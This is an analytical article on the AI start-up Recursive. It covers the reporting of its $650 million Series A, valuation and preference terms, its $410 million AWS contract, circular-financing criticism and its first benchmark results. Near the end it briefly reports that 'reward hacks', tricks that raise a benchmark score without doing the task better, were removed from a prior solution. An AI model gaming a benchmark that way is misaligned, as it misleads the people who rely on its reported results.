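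The $4 billion in the headline of the New York Times article in The Star is more likely to be $4.65 billion rounded down than the pre-money valuation. The article's text values the company at "more than" $4 billion, which is true of $4.65 billion but not of a pre-money valuation of exactly $4 billion.

The rounding was misleading in one place, where the article described Ricursive Intelligence as "also valued" at $4 billion. Ricursive's law firm, Latham & Watkins (2026), gave that figure as post-money, and Recursive's post-money valuation was 16% higher.

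Other versions of the numbers are also conversions or roundings. BusinessCloud gave £480 million raised and a valuation of around £3.5 billion. In October Huxiu put the valuation at nearly $4.7 billion, which is $4.65 billion rounded up, not evidence of a new valuation. Tech.eu's funding database records €555,158,878, which is presumably $650 million converted at one day's exchange rate rather than an exact sum from a contract.

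### April and May compared

| | Reported in April | Announced in May |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | At least $500 million, possibly up to $1 billion | $650 million, or slightly more |
| Valuation | $4 billion | $4.65 billion |
| Basis of the valuation | Pre-money | Not stated, but almost certainly post-money |
| Lead investors | GV | GV and Greycroft |
| Other investors named | Nvidia | AMD Ventures and Nvidia |
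| Source | Financial Times, citing unnamed people | The company, GV and WSGR |

The May figures fall within the range the Financial Times gave, and none of its facts about the deal turned out to be wrong. However, its list of investors omitted Greycroft, which January's reports had named, and AMD, which no earlier report had mentioned and which may have joined the round after mid-April.

The extra $150 million diluted the other shareholders slightly. The stake bought with the first $500 million fell from 11.1% to 10.8%, and the stake held by the founders and other existing owners fell from 88.9% to 86.0%.

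### Who else invested

Recursive named four investors, but at least three other firms present themselves as backers. Amplify Partners, a venture firm, wrote in *Announcing our investment in Recursive Super Intelligence* that it had known several members of the team for many years. It had earlier backed Gantry, the start-up that Josh Tobin ran before he became Recursive's chief technology officer. DCVC, another US venture firm, lists Recursive in its portfolio and gives 2026 as the year of its first investment. South Park Commons, a community for founders that also invests in them, includes Recursive among its companies and links it to Tobin and Tim Shi. Its entry still describes Tobin as an OpenAI employee, so that part probably predates the launch.

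None of the three gives an amount or names the round. They may have put smaller sums into the $650 million. The company's phrase "major participation" doesn't rule out minor participants, and companies often name only the largest investors in an announcement. Or they may have invested before the round, perhaps through SAFEs, in which case their stakes could be part of the $4 billion. DCVC's date doesn't help decide between the two, since Recursive was only weeks old when 2026 began.

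Databases don't settle it either. Tech.eu's database lists one round and four investors, all of which could have come from the announcement. Preqin lists NVentures, Nvidia's venture capital arm, whereas the company named Nvidia itself. Preqin may be right, because NVentures invested in Ricursive. But it also dates the $650 million to December 2025, before the first reported talks, so its entry is too unreliable to correct other sources.

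USVC, the fund for individual savers, joined the round after the announcement. It wrote in its newsletter that it had negotiated an allocation and called its investment a "direct position". But USVC's *Schedule of Investments* for 30 June lists only one direct shareholding, in Mercury Technologies, and doesn't mention Recursive. USVC either completed the purchase after that date or held its interest through one of the other funds and vehicles on the list. Those cost a total of $19.0 million, so if they included its interest in Recursive, USVC paid for less than 3% of the round.

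### Why the round stopped at $650 million

Nobody involved has publicly explained why Recursive took $650 million when the Financial Times had reported that it could raise up to $1 billion. The company has not published its original target or the total that investors offered.

Taking another $350 million at the same price would have cut the existing owners' stake from 86.0% to 80.0%. The founders may have decided that the cash wasn't worth 6 percentage points of the company. USVC writes that a company in such demand can typically choose its investors and may keep the list of shareholders short, which offers some support for the idea that the founders could be selective. But this is a general remark from a fund that was selling its own shares to the public, and it isn't evidence that Recursive refused any particular offer.

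It's also unclear whether Recursive left the round open. The Decoder called $650 million the final total, but GV and WSGR didn't call it final or mention a later closing. USVC's purchase is the only public sign that an investor joined after 13 May. That purchase may not have increased the total, because an announced sum can include shares reserved for investors who haven't yet paid.

If Recursive did sell more shares, the amounts were probably small. Another $100 million at the same price would have brought the total to $750 million and the valuation to $4.75 billion. Dina (2026), in *Recursive puts $410m, most of its raise, into one AWS deal*, still gave the total as $650 million on 29 July, and Huxiu used the same figure on 14 October. But these reports may have copied an old total, or Recursive may have raised money without announcing it, so this evidence is only moderately strong.

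### A Series A

The round was a Series A. WSGR, the company's law firm, used that name in the headline and text of its notice. The firm is the best available source for the name because lawyers write the documents that create a series of preferred stock.

The competing labels, from "seed" to "pre-Series A", have much weaker support. They date from April, when none of the sites using them had a named source for the terms. GV's "early" fits any of these labels. Tech.eu's database lists the round as "Other", probably because whoever made the entry had no label to use.

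A company can call its first sale of preferred stock a Series A, so the name doesn't prove that Recursive had an earlier seed round. A seed round would help explain why Amplify Partners, DCVC and South Park Commons are missing from the announcement, but no public account gives a date, an amount or a price for one.

### What the parties never disclosed

Recursive announced the total raised and the valuation but few other details, and it did not publish how much each investor paid. If GV and Greycroft had put in $200 million each, each would own 4.3% of the company. Even a single investor who supplied the whole $650 million would own 14.0%, so unless some shares carry extra votes, no new investor can have bought close to a controlling stake in this round.

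Investors with small stakes usually get their influence from the contract instead. A lead investor often asks for a board seat and the right to block certain decisions, such as a sale of the company. Recursive did not announce who sits on its board or whether investors have any such rights. The board is also normally the body that could hold the executives to the company's promise, made in its launch statement, to "prioritise safety" while building AI that improves itself.

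The rights attached to the new shares are also unknown, and they can change what a $4.65 billion valuation means. Instead of using their right to be paid first in a sale, preferred stockholders can usually convert to common stock and take their percentage of the price if that is worth more. Some investors negotiate to get back twice what they paid. Others get their money back and then also share in the remainder. Here is what the new investors would receive together under each arrangement, if Recursive sold itself without having raised any more money:

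| Terms of the preferred stock | Sale at $3 billion | Sale at $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Money back once, or convert | $650 million | $1.40 billion |
| Money back twice, or convert | $1.30 billion | $1.40 billion |
| Money back once, plus 14.0% of the remainder | $978 million | $1.96 billion |

The press release is consistent with all three arrangements. Under the first, which is the most common, the new investors lose nothing unless the sale price falls below $650 million, while the founders' shares lose value as soon as it falls below $4.65 billion. An investor with that protection can accept a higher valuation than one buying common stock. Terms more favorable to the investors, such as those in the second or third row, would make the headline price an even poorer guide to the value of the common stock.

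Recursive did not say whether any of the $650 million went to founders or staff selling their own shares. Probably little or none did. Money paid for existing shares doesn't add to a company's value, so if $50 million had gone to the founders, a pre-money valuation of $4 billion would have led to a post-money valuation of $4.6 billion rather than the announced $4.65 billion.

The number of shares, the price per share, the round's closing date and the legal entity that issued the stock are also missing. USVC's schedule lists 282,112 shares of Mercury Technologies Series D preferred stock at a cost of $4,999,984, or $17.72 a share. A similar line for Recursive would fill the most important gap by giving the price of a Series A share. Dividing the $4 billion pre-money valuation by that price would then give the number of shares before the round.

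## What a $4.65 billion price means for a company without a product

Even with a published share price, an outsider could not tell what all of Recursive is worth, because the new investors bought only 14.0% of it. On a stock market, owners who think a share is overpriced can sell it, and traders can bet that it will fall. The price in a private round doesn't reflect those opinions. An investor who studied Recursive in February and thought it was worth $1 billion would have declined to buy, and the price would not have changed.

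The price was also far above the normal range for a Series A. Recursive's law firm, Wilson Sonsini, publishes statistics on the deals it handles in *The Entrepreneurs Report* (2026). Among those deals, the median pre-money valuation for Series A rounds was $80 million in the second quarter of 2026, when Recursive announced its financing. Recursive's was 50 times that, and it also exceeded the median of about $2.6 billion for companies at Series C or later, which usually have customers.

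### The right to be repaid first

Lawyers call the preferred stockholders' right to be paid first a liquidation preference. The standard one-times version repays what the investors put in.

If a technology company bought Recursive for $1 billion, the new investors' 14.0% stake alone would bring them about $140 million. With a one-times preference, they could instead take $650 million, leaving $350 million for the founders, staff and any earlier investors. That is less than 9% of the $4 billion those people's shares were worth at the round's price.

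Recursive's terms are not public, but most venture financings use standard ones. Of the second-quarter financings covered in Cooley's *Record $85.7 Billion Invested; Up Rounds Remain Strong* (2026), 95.8% had a one-times liquidation preference. In 96.4%, the stock was nonparticipating, which means its holders can either get their money back or convert to common stock, but not both. These figures rose to 97.5% and 98.1% in the next quarter, according to Cooley's *Q3 2026 Venture Financing Report* (2026). Wilson Sonsini adds that investors competing for the most sought-after rounds have had less need to insist on aggressive protections. Recursive's round seems to have been one of those, so standard terms are the best guess, but an uncertain one, because few of the deals behind these percentages can have looked much like a $650 million Series A.

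Even standard terms can push a headline valuation well above what a company is worth. Suppose the investors believe Recursive is equally likely to sell eventually for $1 billion or $4.65 billion. They get $650 million either way, so that is a fair price for their shares, ignoring any reward for waiting. Without anyone making a mistake or hiding anything, the headline valuation is 65% higher than the average sale price of $2.83 billion.

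*Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2017) measured this effect across 135 US unicorns, private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. It used the financial terms in each company's legal filings to model the value of each class of share separately, instead of pricing every share like the newest preferred stock. The final version, published in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2020, found that reported post-money valuations were on average 48% above fair value, and that 14 companies were reported at more than double their fair value. Common shares, which lack the protections, were overvalued by 56%. After adjusting for the terms, 65 of the 135 companies were worth less than $1 billion.

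If Recursive's valuation were 48% too high, the company would be worth about $3.1 billion. But that average may not apply to a first large round. Much of the overvaluation in the study came from terms well beyond a standard preference. In 15% of the companies, recent investors were guaranteed a return if the company went public, and in 24% they could veto a public listing at a low price. In 30% they ranked ahead of all other investors, but Recursive may have had no earlier preferred stockholders to rank ahead of. The study's model is also based on the assumption that the latest investors paid a fair price for their own shares, so it can't be used to test whether they overpaid.

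Some AI start-ups sell shares at two prices and advertise the higher valuation. Foley & Lardner's *The Art of the Two-Step* gives the example of a lead investor who buys at a $200 million post-money valuation, and others who buy three to eight weeks later at a price based on a $500 million valuation. Recursive probably didn't do this, since the April and May figures both fit a pre-money valuation of $4 billion.

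### How large Recursive has to become

The new investors paid $650 million for 14.0% of the company. Early-stage investors aim for ten times their money, according to the computer scientist Oren Etzioni in *The Virgin Unicorns*, an article on Recursive and eleven other AI companies with billion-dollar valuations and almost nothing to sell. To meet that target, the new investors' stake would have to be worth $6.5 billion.

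Later funding rounds will dilute the stake. Four more rounds that each sold 16% of the company would cut it roughly in half, to 7.0%. For 7.0% to be worth $6.5 billion, Recursive has to be worth about $93 billion. If every other outcome returns nothing, a 10% chance of reaching that value is enough to break even on average.

Breaking even is a poor result on money that investors can't easily get back for years. At 20% a year, money grows to about 3.6 times its starting amount in seven years. An investor who wants that return therefore needs a 36% chance of the $93 billion outcome. The table repeats the calculation for other outcomes, again assuming that the stake halves and that the investors otherwise get nothing:

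| Final value of Recursive | Value of the 7.0% stake | Multiple of the investment | Chance needed to break even | Chance needed for 20% a year over seven years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $9.3 billion | $650 million | 1 | 100% | Impossible |
| $46.5 billion | $3.25 billion | 5 | 20% | 72% |
| $93 billion | $6.5 billion | 10 | 10% | 36% |
| $465 billion | $32.5 billion | 50 | 2% | 7% |
| $930 billion | $65 billion | 100 | 1% | 4% |

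Recursive could double in value and its Series A investors would still have made no profit after dilution. Their liquidation preference can reduce their losses if the company does badly. If half of the failures ended in a sale that repaid the investors in full, the probability of the $93 billion outcome needed for them to break even would fall from 10% to about 5%.

Other AI companies have made gains on this scale. Garfinkle (2025) reported in *The AI boom is driving valuations sky-high almost overnight* that Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $183 billion later that year. The valuation of the coding tool Cursor rose elevenfold in about a year, from $2.6 billion to $29.3 billion. Unlike Recursive in May, both companies already had paying customers.

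Etzioni applies the tenfold target to all twelve companies at once. Together they were worth about $127 billion on paper, so if one succeeds and the others return nothing, the winner has to be worth about $1.3 trillion. That bar is too high. Investors usually aim for ten times their money on a single deal because they expect most of their deals to fail, and a tenfold return on a whole portfolio would be extraordinary. Someone who held the same percentage of all twelve companies would get their money back if the one winner reached $127 billion, or about $254 billion if later rounds halved the stake, which is still a high valuation for a company that has yet to sell anything.

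### Paying for researchers

The investors point first to the team. GV describes the companies that define their markets as "human capital companies at their core", and USVC wrote that Recursive's team alone could justify investing before the company has substantial revenue. GV also notes that four Recursive employees wrote the Darwin Gödel Machine paper with co-founder Jeff Clune. The paper describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code, which is close to what Recursive wants to build.

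If the company fails, a buyer may still pay for its researchers, because such people are scarce. Radical Ventures, a venture firm that backs several competing laboratories, wrote that a growing number of investors treat elite AI researchers as an asset class, partly because they think the researchers' value offers some protection against losses. A recent deal supports this view. NEA's *The AI Neolab Wild West* reports that in May 2026 the software company SAP committed more than €1 billion to acquire Prior Labs, a specialist AI team, though that sum may include later spending as well as the purchase price. A similar sale of Recursive could repay the $650 million its investors put in, provided they have a standard liquidation preference and no later investors rank ahead of them.

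But the protection is weakest when investors need it most, because they own shares in a company whose researchers can leave. Etzioni cites Inflection AI, which raised $1.5 billion on its founders' reputations. In 2024 Microsoft hired its team and licensed its technology, leaving little more than a shell. Radical Ventures' *The Rise of the NeoLab* warns that such deals can limit or exclude payments to investors, and that the number of natural buyers is shrinking. It also says that when a laboratory runs out of money and confidence, larger companies can lure its people away with ten times the pay.

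Recursive's price is also far higher than a sale of its team would be likely to fetch. With 26 to 29 people, $4.65 billion comes to between $160 million and $180 million per person. Etzioni complains that investors are "pricing CVs, not products", and in May Recursive had no product or published results. The founders did much of their best-known work with the computers and colleagues of much larger companies, so that work doesn't show that this group, with this plan and a smaller budget, can make an AI system keep improving itself. Recursive published research results later in 2026, after the investors had agreed the price.

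The team therefore limits the possible loss more than it explains the valuation. A $1 billion sale would be a good recovery for the Series A investors, but the price would be less than a quarter of the valuation at which they invested.

### A small chance of a very large payoff

The rest of the price has to reflect the possibility of enormous success. USVC admitted that $4.65 billion "appears to be an extraordinary price" and said it had judged the investment mainly on what Recursive could become if its thesis is right. Radical Ventures makes the same argument about a portfolio of these laboratories, saying that most will not reach the frontier but one that does may pay for the rest.

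Tom Biegala of the venture firm Bison Ventures told Garfinkle that investors were paying for "option value" on new laboratories becoming the next OpenAI or Anthropic. The term fits because a shareholder can lose only the money invested but can gain many times as much. Biegala thinks many of the companies will never justify their valuations, and he expects losses. Etzioni quotes a harsher description from the investor Howard Marks, "lottery-ticket thinking". Unlike a lottery ticket, which sells for more than it is worth on average, an option with long odds is a sensible purchase at the right price.

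The price determines how small a chance of success investors can accept, so USVC is wrong to argue that with so much at stake, the question is no longer whether $4.65 billion is expensive. If investors had put in the same $650 million at half the valuation, they would own twice as much, and a 5% chance of a $93 billion company would be enough to break even. Neither GV nor USVC gave a probability of success when explaining its investment, so it's impossible to tell whether they thought the odds justified the price or only that the potential payoff was large enough.

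Biotechnology is a useful comparison because investors there regularly pay for research that may never become a product. According to Etzioni, a Bentley University study of 319 biotech companies that went public between 1997 and 2016 found that together they created over $100 billion in net shareholder value, although more than half failed. Etzioni also describes the augmented-reality company Magic Leap and the video service Quibi, which did not succeed despite their famous founders, and OpenAI, which had no consumer product for seven years before ChatGPT. Each side likes to cite individual cases like these, but they are weaker evidence than the study. People remember those companies because of how they turned out, so they are little help in estimating the odds.

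Etzioni thinks the comparison breaks down over financing, because biotech investors release money in instalments as the science progresses, while AI investors hand over one large sum. The contrast is weaker than he suggests, since Cooley found instalments in only 29.6% of its life sciences financings in the second quarter of 2026. Recursive also hasn't published its payment schedule, so outsiders can't tell whether its investors paid everything at once. A more serious difference is that a successful drug usually has a patent and a known group of patients, whereas Recursive would still have to find a way to profit from an AI system that improves itself.

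It would also have to do so before much richer competitors. According to The Next Web, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark sees a roughly 60% chance that by the end of 2028 some AI system will be able to train a more powerful successor without human help. Suppose he is right, and Recursive can reach $93 billion only if such a system exists. Investors then break even if Recursive has a one-in-six chance of turning that breakthrough into a $93 billion company. To earn 20% a year over seven years, they need that chance to be about 60%. One in six may be plausible for an exceptional team, but 60% is hard to believe when the breakthrough could just as well come from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

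Those companies are already working on it. The Next Web reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 developed a method that made the company's models generate text more than 20% faster, and that Google DeepMind has built a coding agent, AlphaEvolve, for scientific and algorithmic discovery. Efrati reports in *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On ‘RSI’* that Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, says recursive self-improvement has to happen to justify the industry's unprecedented capital spending. By Radical Ventures' count, the leading laboratories have raised nearly $400 billion in total, about 600 times as much as Recursive raised in this round.

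A company can catch up with a richer rival. OpenAI and Anthropic together raised only $5.3 billion in the seven years before ChatGPT, according to Radical Ventures, and still caught up with Google. The Next Web notes that none of the large laboratories has organised its whole business around self-improvement, and that focus may help Recursive find something they miss. But a large laboratory can immediately use a 20% gain across products with a huge number of users, while Recursive first has to find a customer. An unnamed investor quoted in Huxiu's *半年砸进200亿元，顶级资本正在疯狂下注* (2026) says that research may now be the product itself. The research would have to be valuable enough to sell and hard enough for rivals to copy, and in May there was no evidence of either.

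### A place in later rounds

Buying early can also secure a place in later rounds. USVC argues that by the time a research programme like Recursive's is obvious to everyone, the price may be very different. Huxiu describes similar thinking among investors in China, who buy at early valuations to secure a place in the next stage of AI.

Investors often negotiate pro rata rights, which let them buy enough shares in each later round to keep their percentage. If Recursive sold $2 billion of new shares next year, investors holding 14.0% with such rights could buy about $280 million of them. They could decide after seeing the research results and invest nothing if the results were bad. Recursive has not disclosed whether its investors have these rights.

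The value of such a right depends on the later price. If Recursive succeeds but charges new investors the full value of its shares, the right to buy them is worth little. It's worth more when a popular company sells shares for less than they're worth and turns most buyers away. That can happen, and prices in this field have moved quickly. Huxiu reports that Mirendil, another start-up working on self-improving AI, went from a $1 billion valuation to talks at $5 billion within a quarter.

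A later round can also hurt earlier investors. Radical Ventures says that compute typically accounts for well over half of spending at laboratories like Recursive, and that venture capital alone rarely covers it at the largest scale. In July Recursive agreed to pay Amazon $410 million for cloud computing over several years. A company with bills that large may have to raise money before it has results to show. Radical Ventures lists among the main risks that a laboratory may be unable to pay for its next block of compute without selling too large a stake in itself.

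In those conditions, existing investors may have to invest again to protect their stakes. Under a pay-to-play provision, those who don't buy into a later round lose some of their rights. Cooley found such provisions in 8.4% of its deals in the second quarter of 2026 and 11.1% in the third, the highest share since its reports began in 2014. New investors can also demand to be repaid before everyone else, as they did in 16% of Wilson Sonsini's Series B and later financings in the first half of the year. If Recursive raised another $1 billion on those terms, spent it and then sold itself for $1 billion, the new investors would take all the money. The Series A investors would lose their $650 million unless they had bought into that round too.

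## July 2026: $410 million committed to Amazon's cloud

On 28 July 2026, eleven weeks after its launch, Recursive announced a multi-year, $410 million agreement with Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing capacity. Recursive will run its automated research system on AWS. The contract is the only large use of the Series A money the company has disclosed.

Amazon says the two companies also plan to develop infrastructure together for large-scale automated AI research. Neither has explained who will pay for that work or own the result. If Recursive builds its system around tools that work only on AWS, moving to another cloud will be expensive, and Amazon will have less reason to offer a good price when the contract ends.

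The companies did not disclose how long the contract lasts, when payments fall due, which chips Recursive will use or what it owes if it leaves early. Jason Bennett, who runs AWS's work with start-ups, promised "purpose-built compute", which could mean either Amazon's own AI chips or the Nvidia chips that AWS also rents out. Amazon's announcement describes AWS as Recursive's cloud provider, but not as its only one.

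It's also unclear whether Recursive must pay the full $410 million. In many large cloud contracts, the customer agrees to spend a minimum amount, usually in return for lower prices, and pays the difference if it uses less. Under that kind of contract, Recursive would owe the money even if its research stalled. If the $410 million is instead an estimate of what it will use, it has committed to much less.

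### How much of the round the contract takes

The contract equals 63% of the $650 million round. If Recursive paid for all of it from the round, it would have $240 million left. But the spending is spread over several years, so unless Recursive paid in advance, it still had most of the $410 million after the announcement.

The table shows what equal yearly payments would look like. The last column assumes, only for illustration, that each chip rents for $3 an hour.

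| Contract length | Yearly payment | Left of the $650 million after one year, before other costs | Chips running continuously |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $137 million | $513 million | 5,200 |
| 4 years | $103 million | $548 million | 3,900 |
| 5 years | $82 million | $568 million | 3,100 |

Recursive is unlikely to pay the same amount each year. The Russian business site Инк reported that the agreement lets the company add capacity as its project develops, so the early bills may be smaller than the later ones. Recursive could also pay the later bills with money from another share sale or from customers.

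The Next Web's *Recursive is spending two-thirds of its funding on one AWS bill* says the contract is on Recursive's own balance sheet. That is right in that nobody else has publicly promised to pay. But companies generally record cloud services as a cost when they use them, so payments for future years would not normally appear as debt. Investors in a later round would still want to know about those payments, because their cash might go toward them.

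The contract alone doesn't put Recursive under much pressure. If all other costs came to $2 million a year for each of 25 staff, the remaining $240 million would last nearly five years. The next contract is the bigger problem. Socher told the technology site TechCrunch that this was "likely going to be one of the smallest compute deals" Recursive would sign in the next few years. A second deal of the same size would bring the total to $820 million, $170 million more than the round raised.

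So Recursive will have to raise more money if it carries out this plan, and how much its shareholders' stakes shrink will depend on what its experiments produce before it raises that money. Raising $1 billion at a pre-money valuation of $4.65 billion would mean selling 17.7% of the company, compared with 4.8% at $20 billion.

### Why 25 people need so much compute

In an ordinary laboratory, people decide which experiment to run next, and chips may sit idle while they read the last results. Recursive's system decides for itself, so many copies can work at once, including overnight. Each copy needs compute to run the model that proposes a change and writes the code, and more to run the experiment, which often means training another model.

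"For us, it's less about headcount and more about agent count," Socher told TechCrunch. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own. According to Инк, he said Recursive puts into infrastructure the money that an ordinary technology company would spend on a bigger team and running costs. Recursive has about 25 employees, so the contract comes to $16.4 million per employee, or $5.5 million per employee a year if it lasts three years.

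In April, Socher had instead said that the biggest bottleneck was ideas and the speed of testing them. The two remarks are compatible, because more compute speeds up testing and Recursive hopes its agents will supply many of the ideas. If most of those ideas are poor, though, the AWS contract will mainly pay for more failed experiments.

Extra chips also help only with experiments that can run at the same time. A hundred independent one-day experiments take one day on a hundred machines, but if each has to start from the result of the one before, they take a hundred days however many machines Recursive rents. Self-improvement is partly sequential, since an improved system has to exist before it can build its successor. Bennett said AWS would "turn months of sequential research into days of parallel discovery", but that is possible only for the part of the research that Recursive can split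 up.

In April Socher had reason to argue that ideas mattered most, because Recursive was still raising money against rivals with far more compute. In July he had a large compute purchase to explain. NDTV's *When AI Builds AI* reports a broader claim from May, that once self-improvement works, processing power will become humanity's main tool and people will have to choose which disease to cure first. That claim assumes Recursive has already succeeded, so it doesn't show that the company lacks compute now.

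The contract could partly pay for itself if Recursive's system makes the company's experiments more efficient. The Next Web notes that much of the system's output so far consists of efficiency gains, such as faster code for AI chips and cheaper ways to train models. If Recursive halved the compute an average experiment needs, it could run twice as many for the same money. But Recursive wouldn't save any cash if it had promised to spend a minimum amount.

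### The charge of circular financing

Two of Recursive's investors make chips and a third belongs to a company with its own cloud, so the round is open to the common criticism that AI financing is circular. In circular financing, a supplier gives money to a customer, which uses it to buy the supplier's products. The supplier can then report growing sales that partly depend on its own cash.

Amazon's deal with OpenAI in February 2026 is a much larger example. According to Világgazdaság's *Egymásnak adják a milliárdokat az AI-óriások* (2026), Amazon announced a $50 billion investment, with $15 billion coming first and the rest subject to conditions. In the same agreement, OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to its existing $38 billion AWS contract. The $50 billion is an investment in OpenAI and the $100 billion is OpenAI's promise to buy services, so their sum does not measure how much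 new money OpenAI received.

*Circular relationships among AI firms* (Frost, Kansal and colleagues, 2026), a paper by economists at the Bank for International Settlements, tries to measure how common this is, using data on 1,246 AI companies from 2021 to 2025. It defines an investment relationship as circular if the two companies also traded with each other at any point in those years. Circular deals made up 16.1% of the investment deals between AI companies but 46.4% of their value. The 46.4% overstates the circular share, because the full value of a funding round counts as circular if even one of its investors also trades with the company.

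In 64% of the circular relationships, the investor supplied the company it invested in. This can be sensible because a supplier sees how quickly its customer's usage is growing and may judge its prospects better than an outside lender can. But if the customer fails, the supplier can lose on both its shares and its sales. Boursorama's *L'IA se finance à 55% en circuit fermé* says the study cites the precedent of Lucent and Nortel, which lent telecoms operators the money to buy their equipment before the telecoms bubble burst.

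The strongest criticism comes from Liu and Mishra, who argue in *Who's paying whom?* that outsiders can't tell how much of the demand behind the boom comes from real end users. Their example is Firmus, an Australian data centre builder. Nvidia owns shares in it, supplies the technology for its data centres and has agreed to rent capacity from one of them for up to $30 billion over six years.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has examined 14 such transactions. They involved about $300 billion of equity, $650 billion of debt and $1.4 trillion of promised purchases, according to Financial Express' *$650 bn in debt, $1.4 tn in future revenue*. If the AI companies struggle, their backers could lose money on the shares, fail to recover the debt and miss expected sales. The IMF's Jason Wu warned of a "triple whammy", according to Stan (2026) in *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen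 a market correction*. In November the Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", according to Milliken and Seers in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave the fullest reply in a CNBC interview in August. *Nvidia CEO defends AI financing push, says risks remain low* (Avcıoğlu, 2026) reports his argument that AI start-ups need tens of billions of dollars before they make a profit and lack the financial history to borrow cheaply. If one of them fails, he said, other customers can use the same computing equipment. That works when a single company fails, but much less well if demand for AI falls everywhere, the case that worries the IMF.

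In October Huang told Handelsblatt that Nvidia could not have financed OpenAI's demand, according to dts Nachrichtenagentur's *Nvidia-Chef weist Kritik an Investitionen in Kunden zurück* (2026). He said Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI, which needs far more than that for compute. This argument works well against the claim that Nvidia pays for all its own sales, but less well against the claim that its support makes other people's money available. Nvidia is also guaranteeing up to $105 billion for OpenAI's planned Ohio campus, and such a guarantee helps a developer borrow.

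Huang spoke less carefully at a Goldman Sachs conference in September, saying that Nvidia puts in 1 and gets back 100, according to 聯合新聞網's *黃仁勳回應輝達循環融資疑慮 妙答投入1拿回100那就多做點*. At that rate, Nvidia's $30 billion investment in OpenAI would have to bring in $3 trillion.

Some analysts see little danger to the wider industry. Jan Frederik Slijkerman of the bank ING told DW (*AI ecosystem's 'circular' investment*, 2026) that the large suppliers' strong finances reduce the risk and that real demand appears to support the investment.

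### Does the charge fit Recursive?

Amazon took no shares in Recursive, according to both The Next Web and Инк, and Amazon's own list of the company's backers doesn't include Amazon. Its sales to Recursive therefore don't depend on Amazon's own investment. Any circle has to run through the companies that did invest:

| Company | Invested in Recursive | How its money could return as sales | What is known |
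|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Yes, amount unknown | Recursive pays AWS, and AWS buys Nvidia chips | Chips undisclosed |
| AMD | Yes, through AMD Ventures, amount unknown | Recursive pays AWS, and AWS buys AMD processors | Chips undisclosed |
| Alphabet | Yes, through GV, amount unknown | Recursive rents capacity from Google Cloud | Recursive chose AWS for this contract |
| Amazon | No | None, because it put no money in | Sells cloud services to Recursive |

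Suppose Nvidia invested $100 million, or 15.4% of the round. The same share of the AWS bill is $63 million. If AWS spent half of that on Nvidia chips, Nvidia would receive about $32 million in sales. At the 75% profit margin reported in Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026), it would earn about $24 million in profit, or about a quarter of its investment. The true amount could be lower, since AWS buys chips for many customers and may already own the ones Recursive will use.

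Nvidia's investment would have caused the chip sales from the whole contract, rather than just the part its own money pays for, only if Recursive could not have signed without it. If April's anonymous reports of demand for up to $1 billion were right, others would probably have replaced Nvidia's money. The sales would also be a poor motive for investing. If half of the $410 million went on Nvidia chips, they would come to $205 million, which is twice the assumed investment but only about 0.2% of Nvidia's revenue in a single quarter.

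There is also no sign that the chip makers pushed up the valuation, which was already under discussion in January, before any report named them as investors.

Nvidia made a more obviously circular deal the day before the AWS announcement. According to Axios, Nvidia said it would invest in Safe Superintelligence, the start-up of OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, and that the deal would let the start-up increase its compute tenfold. The two companies would also work together on Nvidia's computing platforms. Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, puts the investment at $5 billion, more than Recursive's May valuation. Recursive's investors and cloud provider are different companies, and it signed with them at least two months apart.

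The charge of circular financing is therefore weak for this contract. The charge would be stronger if Recursive bought chips directly from Nvidia or AMD, or if either had made its investment conditional on such purchases. USVC's comment that Recursive runs on their hardware isn't evidence that Recursive promised to buy any.

### Alphabet as backer and competitor

Alphabet's interests conflict more than the chip makers' do. It owns Google DeepMind, which is working on AI that improves itself, and through GV it co-led the financing of Recursive, which wants to build such AI first. Recursive then agreed to spend part of the money it had raised from Alphabet and others on AWS, one of Google Cloud's main competitors.

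Recursive's choice of AWS is good evidence that GV did not make its investment conditional on Recursive using only Google's cloud. Recursive could still rent some capacity from Google, since nobody has called the AWS agreement exclusive. Google would have had a reason to want the business. The Next Web reports that rival laboratories such as David Silver's have gone to Google Cloud or Microsoft's Azure, and that AWS can use Recursive to attract others.

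Alphabet's investment may work as a hedge, because it could profit even if someone outside Google makes self-improving AI work first, but the hedge is small. If GV invested $200 million and Recursive reached the $93 billion valuation at which its Series A investors would make ten times their money, GV's shares would be worth about $2 billion. That would offset little of Alphabet's loss if Recursive took a large amount of business from Google.

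Recursive has to worry about what a competitor might learn. It has not disclosed what information GV receives or whether GV may share any of it with the rest of Alphabet. Frost and colleagues point out that a supplier can see how heavily a customer uses its products and how fast the customer is growing. Using Google Cloud would also have given Alphabet that information about Recursive.

By choosing AWS, Recursive kept its main computing contract away from Alphabet, a rival, but Amazon has large stakes in two other rivals. It has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, according to DW, as well as in OpenAI, and both are trying to automate AI research.

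## To December 2026: research results, products and rivals' valuations

On 11 June, four weeks after announcing its round, Recursive published its first research results. They gave outsiders a first look at what investors had bought. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reports records on three public tests:

| Test | Task | Previous record | Recursive's result | Improvement |
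|---|---|---|---|---|
| NanoChat Autoresearch | Train the best small language model possible in five minutes on one chip | 0.9372 bits per byte | 0.9109 bits per byte | 2.8% lower error |
| NanoGPT Speedrun | Train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible | 79.7 seconds | 77.5 seconds | 2.8% less time |
| SOL-ExecBench | Speed up 235 small programs that run on Nvidia chips | 0.699 out of 1 | 0.754 out of 1 | 18% of the remaining gap closed |

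The NanoChat test comes from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Bits per byte measures a model's errors in predicting text it has not seen, so a lower number is better. The previous record belonged to autoresearch@home, a public project in which several dozen people and hundreds of their AI agents had worked on the problem together. Recursive removed some minor "reward hacks" (tricks that improve the score without doing the task better) from that project's best solution, then ran it ten times to get an average. Recursive itself therefore measured the record it beat, but it also published material from its own runs for others to inspect.

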